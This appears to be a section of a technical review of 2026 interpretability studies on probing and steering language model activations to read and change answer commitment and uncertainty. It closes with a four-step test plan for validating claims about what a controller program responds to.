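Several 2026 studies use probes to find out when a model settles on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes that combine the activations of all the tokens so far to predict the final answer. On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish in 215 of 522 responses. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, the probe began near chance and improved gradually. Stopping the reasoning on MMLU as soon as the probe was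 95% confident, and using its prediction as the answer, kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also found that models often move to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends.

A controller that reads only the text could interrupt a model for seeming undecided when it has already settled. But the text does give some evidence of whether the model has settled. In the study by Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation about twice as often per step in responses where the probe was less confident.

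A model's final answer can sometimes be predicted from its activations before it starts reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed the activations of five small models just before the first word of reasoning to predict their final answers to yes-or-no questions. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did the same for decisions to use a software tool. Activations at that point depend only on the prompt, so these probes can't explain why a controller treats two runs of the same prompt differently.

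A probe can also appear to read a decision when it is reading the next few words the model will write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using logic puzzles in which the model names several candidates before it answers. They applied probes just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in runs where it had not yet named the right one. One probe was right 97% of the time about which candidate the model was about to name, while another was right only 22% of the time about the final answer, close to the 19% expected by chance. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it.

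This does not hold everywhere. With Qwen3-8B and a more powerful probe on MMLU, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned, and it was readable before the model had written any option. The model, task, positions and probe all changed, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. An engineer who probes B for its answer should train a second probe, at the same positions, to predict which option B will mention next.

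### Directions that detect and directions that control

A linear probe reads activations along a direction, and steering pushes them along one. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best direction for reading a state is also the best one for changing it. The tests were mainly on Gemma 2 2B and used questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated these perfectly from questions about real things (an AUC of 1), but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time.

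To compare detection with control, the researchers built two directions from the weights that turn activations into words. The detection direction runs from confident openings such as "The" and "Paris" towards cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". The control direction runs from words such as "Yes" towards refusals such as "No" and "cannot". Across four models with one to nine billion parameters, the angle between them was 78° to 83°. If both directions have length 1, pushing the activations a distance α along the control direction changes the reading along the detection direction by

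α × cos(angle)

The cosine between the control and detection directions is 0.12 to 0.20, so a push along the control direction moves the detector's reading only 12% to 20% as far as an equal push along the detection direction.

The angle is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose both directions by hand and did not search for the best detector or the best control. Two random directions in so many dimensions would also be almost perpendicular. The word lists overlap too. "I" is on the positive side of both, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the words' directions were equally long and perpendicular to one another, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11, or an angle of about 84°. The lists may therefore explain much of the agreement between the four models.

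The steering results are more informative. One detection direction, the difference between the average activations for invented and real things, separated the two perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often. Removing the hand-built detection direction left the model's next-word prediction for "Norlandia" essentially unchanged. Both results suggest that a model can hold information that has little influence on its output. But adding the hand-built direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. In a small comparison with 20 invented things, the model refused 85% of the time with this direction added, 80% with the part of the control direction at right angles to it, and 60% without steering. The phrase "failed control" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for the hand-built direction.

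For output format, by contrast, a single direction both detected whether Gemma would wrap its output in code marks and, when added, stopped it from doing so in every test. None of 100 random directions had any effect. Yet a format detector calculated from the activations was nearly at right angles to this direction too. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered, and they recommend checking whether the direction that changes the behaviour also detects it. The format direction did so almost perfectly, but the direction for invented things had an AUC of only about 0.7.

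A controller's preferred action therefore may not show where the model represents a state. Training selects a steering vector because it improves the reward, and a vector can do that while carrying little information about the state. The features that Cho and colleagues' controller selected may also carry little information about the state. The engineer has to probe B separately to find out where it represents its uncertainty.

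### The belief-action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reading and control in an agent that had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. At each step the agent, gpt-oss-20b, reasoned in text and then moved up, down, left or right.

The researchers used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. From the agent's choices, they also estimated how much it valued each situation. The belief-action gap is then

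(expected value of the best action, given the beliefs) − (expected value of the action taken)

The gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, although the probes decoded the agent's position less accurately after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning made the actions more consistent with the beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. The value estimates are a weak point, because they predicted only 29% of the agent's actions before reasoning and 45% after it, with four possible actions. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so the gaps may not be on the same scale.

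Direct questions gave simpler evidence: in three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. If a controller correctly judged such a move to be bad and intervened, a reader of the log would still be wrong to conclude that the agent couldn't identify the wall.

To follow the decision as it formed, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per step and forced the model to choose an action. In the median case, the preferred action stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. They then trained a readout on the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens before each forced choice. It predicted how strongly the model favoured one action over the others, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A baseline that used the length of the reasoning reached 0.64, so much of the readout's performance may not require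 information about the decision itself.

The next table gives the results of changing the activations of those tokens.

| Change to the activations | Action changed | Changed to the intended action |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the intended action | – | 3.6% |
| Add an equally large random direction | – | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part with activations from another decision | – | 0% |
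| Replace all of them with activations from another decision | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Skip part of one layer | up to 29.2% | no intended action |

Targeted steering did no better than random steering, even though the readout was good at predicting how decided the model was. The steering tried to change which action the model chose, and being able to predict how decided it is gives little reason to expect control over that choice. The researchers also had no steering direction known to work in this model, so the method may have failed for some other reason.

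When replacing all the activations changed the model's action, the new action was the intended one 83% of the time, compared with about a third if the model had picked among the other three actions at random. The replaced activations therefore probably carried information about the choice. How often the action changed is weaker evidence, because disabling part of a layer changed it about as often, and the replacement might have merely disrupted the model.

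Changing the text was far more effective. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that action if it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the action in only 9.6% of cases. Editing activations may have been less effective because the model could still use the activations of all the earlier text after researchers edited those of the last 12 tokens.

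### Reading and steering uncertainty

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) report a case where reading and steering agree. They started from words that express uncertainty or certainty and calculated which directions in the middle of the network make the model more likely to produce those words later. This gave four directions, one each for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The method uses no labels for right and wrong answers.

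To read the model's internal state, the researchers measured how far the activations at the end of the reasoning pointed along these directions. They multiplied the result by the average spread of next-token probabilities. In three open models on four benchmarks, the combined score separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.71, while output length alone reached 0.69. Among answers of similar length, the combined score still reached 0.69, but length fell to 0.52. In that comparison, the internal reading alone reached about 0.67 and the spread of probabilities about 0.66, so each added a little to the other. These figures measure how well the score predicts errors, which a model can also make when it is certain.

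In the steering experiment, the researchers added one direction at a time to Qwen3.5's activations while it read a question or reasoned. The model hesitated on simple questions and appeared less confident. This fits the interpretation, but the evidence consists of selected examples from one model, with a single random seed and no comparison with random directions. The directions also come from words of doubt, so adding them could make the model write hesitantly without making its answer less settled. Measuring how steering changes the probabilities of fixed answer options would help separate these explanations. The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which steering changed how often Gemma abstained, came closer to such a test.

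In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) measured the effect of steering more systematically. They calculated directions from pairs of ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites, then steered models while asking whether a sentence was ambiguous. Steering had a weak but somewhat specific effect, changing the judgements more for the ambiguous sentences than for the rewrites. It improved the calibration of the models' confidence only sporadically. The results of reading and steering can therefore point the same way even when steering gives little practical control.

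### A test plan for claims about cognition

Suppose the engineer claims that the program interrupts B while B is still choosing between answers. The program might instead be responding to B's hesitant style, which continues after B has chosen one. The engineer can test the claim in four steps.

1. **Find a candidate variable.** At many paragraph ends, the engineer copies the run, stops the reasoning and asks for an answer 20 times. B is "settled" if one answer dominates. They train a probe to predict this from B's activations, then test it on new problems against shuffled labels, the length of the text and a probe for the next answer mentioned.
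2. **Relate it to the controller's choices with the prompt fixed.** The engineer repeats the same-prompt test, but compares unsettled runs with settled ones instead of wrong answers with right ones. At the fifth paragraph, for example, the program might choose to interrupt 40% of unsettled runs and 15% of settled ones. The difference should remain when the engineer compares passages with a similar style.
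3. **Change the variable.** The engineer takes a settled run and replaces its activations at that paragraph end with those from an unsettled run of the same problem. They also make the opposite change.
4. **Compare the results with predictions written in advance.** If the claim is right, making B unsettled should spread its final answers more widely and bring the program's interruption rate closer to 40%. Making B settled should do the reverse.

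The timing of the third step depends on what the program reads. If it reads only text, the change can't affect its choice at the fifth paragraph, because that text is already written, so the engineer has to look at the program's choices after the following paragraphs. If the program reads activations, its choice may change at once, but this would happen even if B itself ignored the variable.

The engineer therefore needs both results.

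| Program's choices change as predicted | B's answers change as predicted | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The program responds to something that B uses |
| Yes | No | The program responds to information that B does not use for its answer |
| No | Yes | B uses the variable, but the program responds to something else |
| No | No | The variable is irrelevant, or the change did not work |

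Han and colleagues included useful controls for such swaps. In the logic puzzles, they replaced the activations just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Activations from another mention of the original candidate had almost no effect, so the identity of the candidate mattered. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The swap controlled what the model was about to write, but there was no sign that it controlled the decision, a distinction that a test of the next word alone would have missed.

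To interpret a negative result, the engineer also needs to test a change that should certainly work. Han and colleagues first tried to steer the model towards a different answer just before it wrote one. This failed in all 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the rest of that steering experiment.

### Activations the model would not normally have

Adding a large vector can produce activations unlike any the model has in ordinary use, and its behaviour may then reveal little about how it normally works. When Galeone and colleagues steered too strongly, Gemma repeated "Paris". In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, strong steering made more of the answers unreadable, and steering in random directions changed up to about half of the yes-or-no answers, as guessing would. In every case, steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than random steering of the same size, so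 disruption alone doesn't explain their result.

The engineer should start with small changes, increase them gradually, and check that B still writes normally and answers unrelated questions correctly. An effect that appears only when B's text starts to become incoherent is weak evidence for the claim. Replacing activations with those from another real run avoids some extreme values, but the new activations may still conflict with the surrounding text.

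When the text is edited, as Okcu and colleagues did, the model still computes all its own activations. The engineer could replace a hesitant paragraph with a firm one that contains the same reasoning, then repeat the measurements. A text edit can change many internal variables at once, so the engineer can't tell from it which one mattered. If text edits and activation swaps both change B's answers and the program's choices as predicted, the claim is much better supported, because the two methods have different weaknesses.
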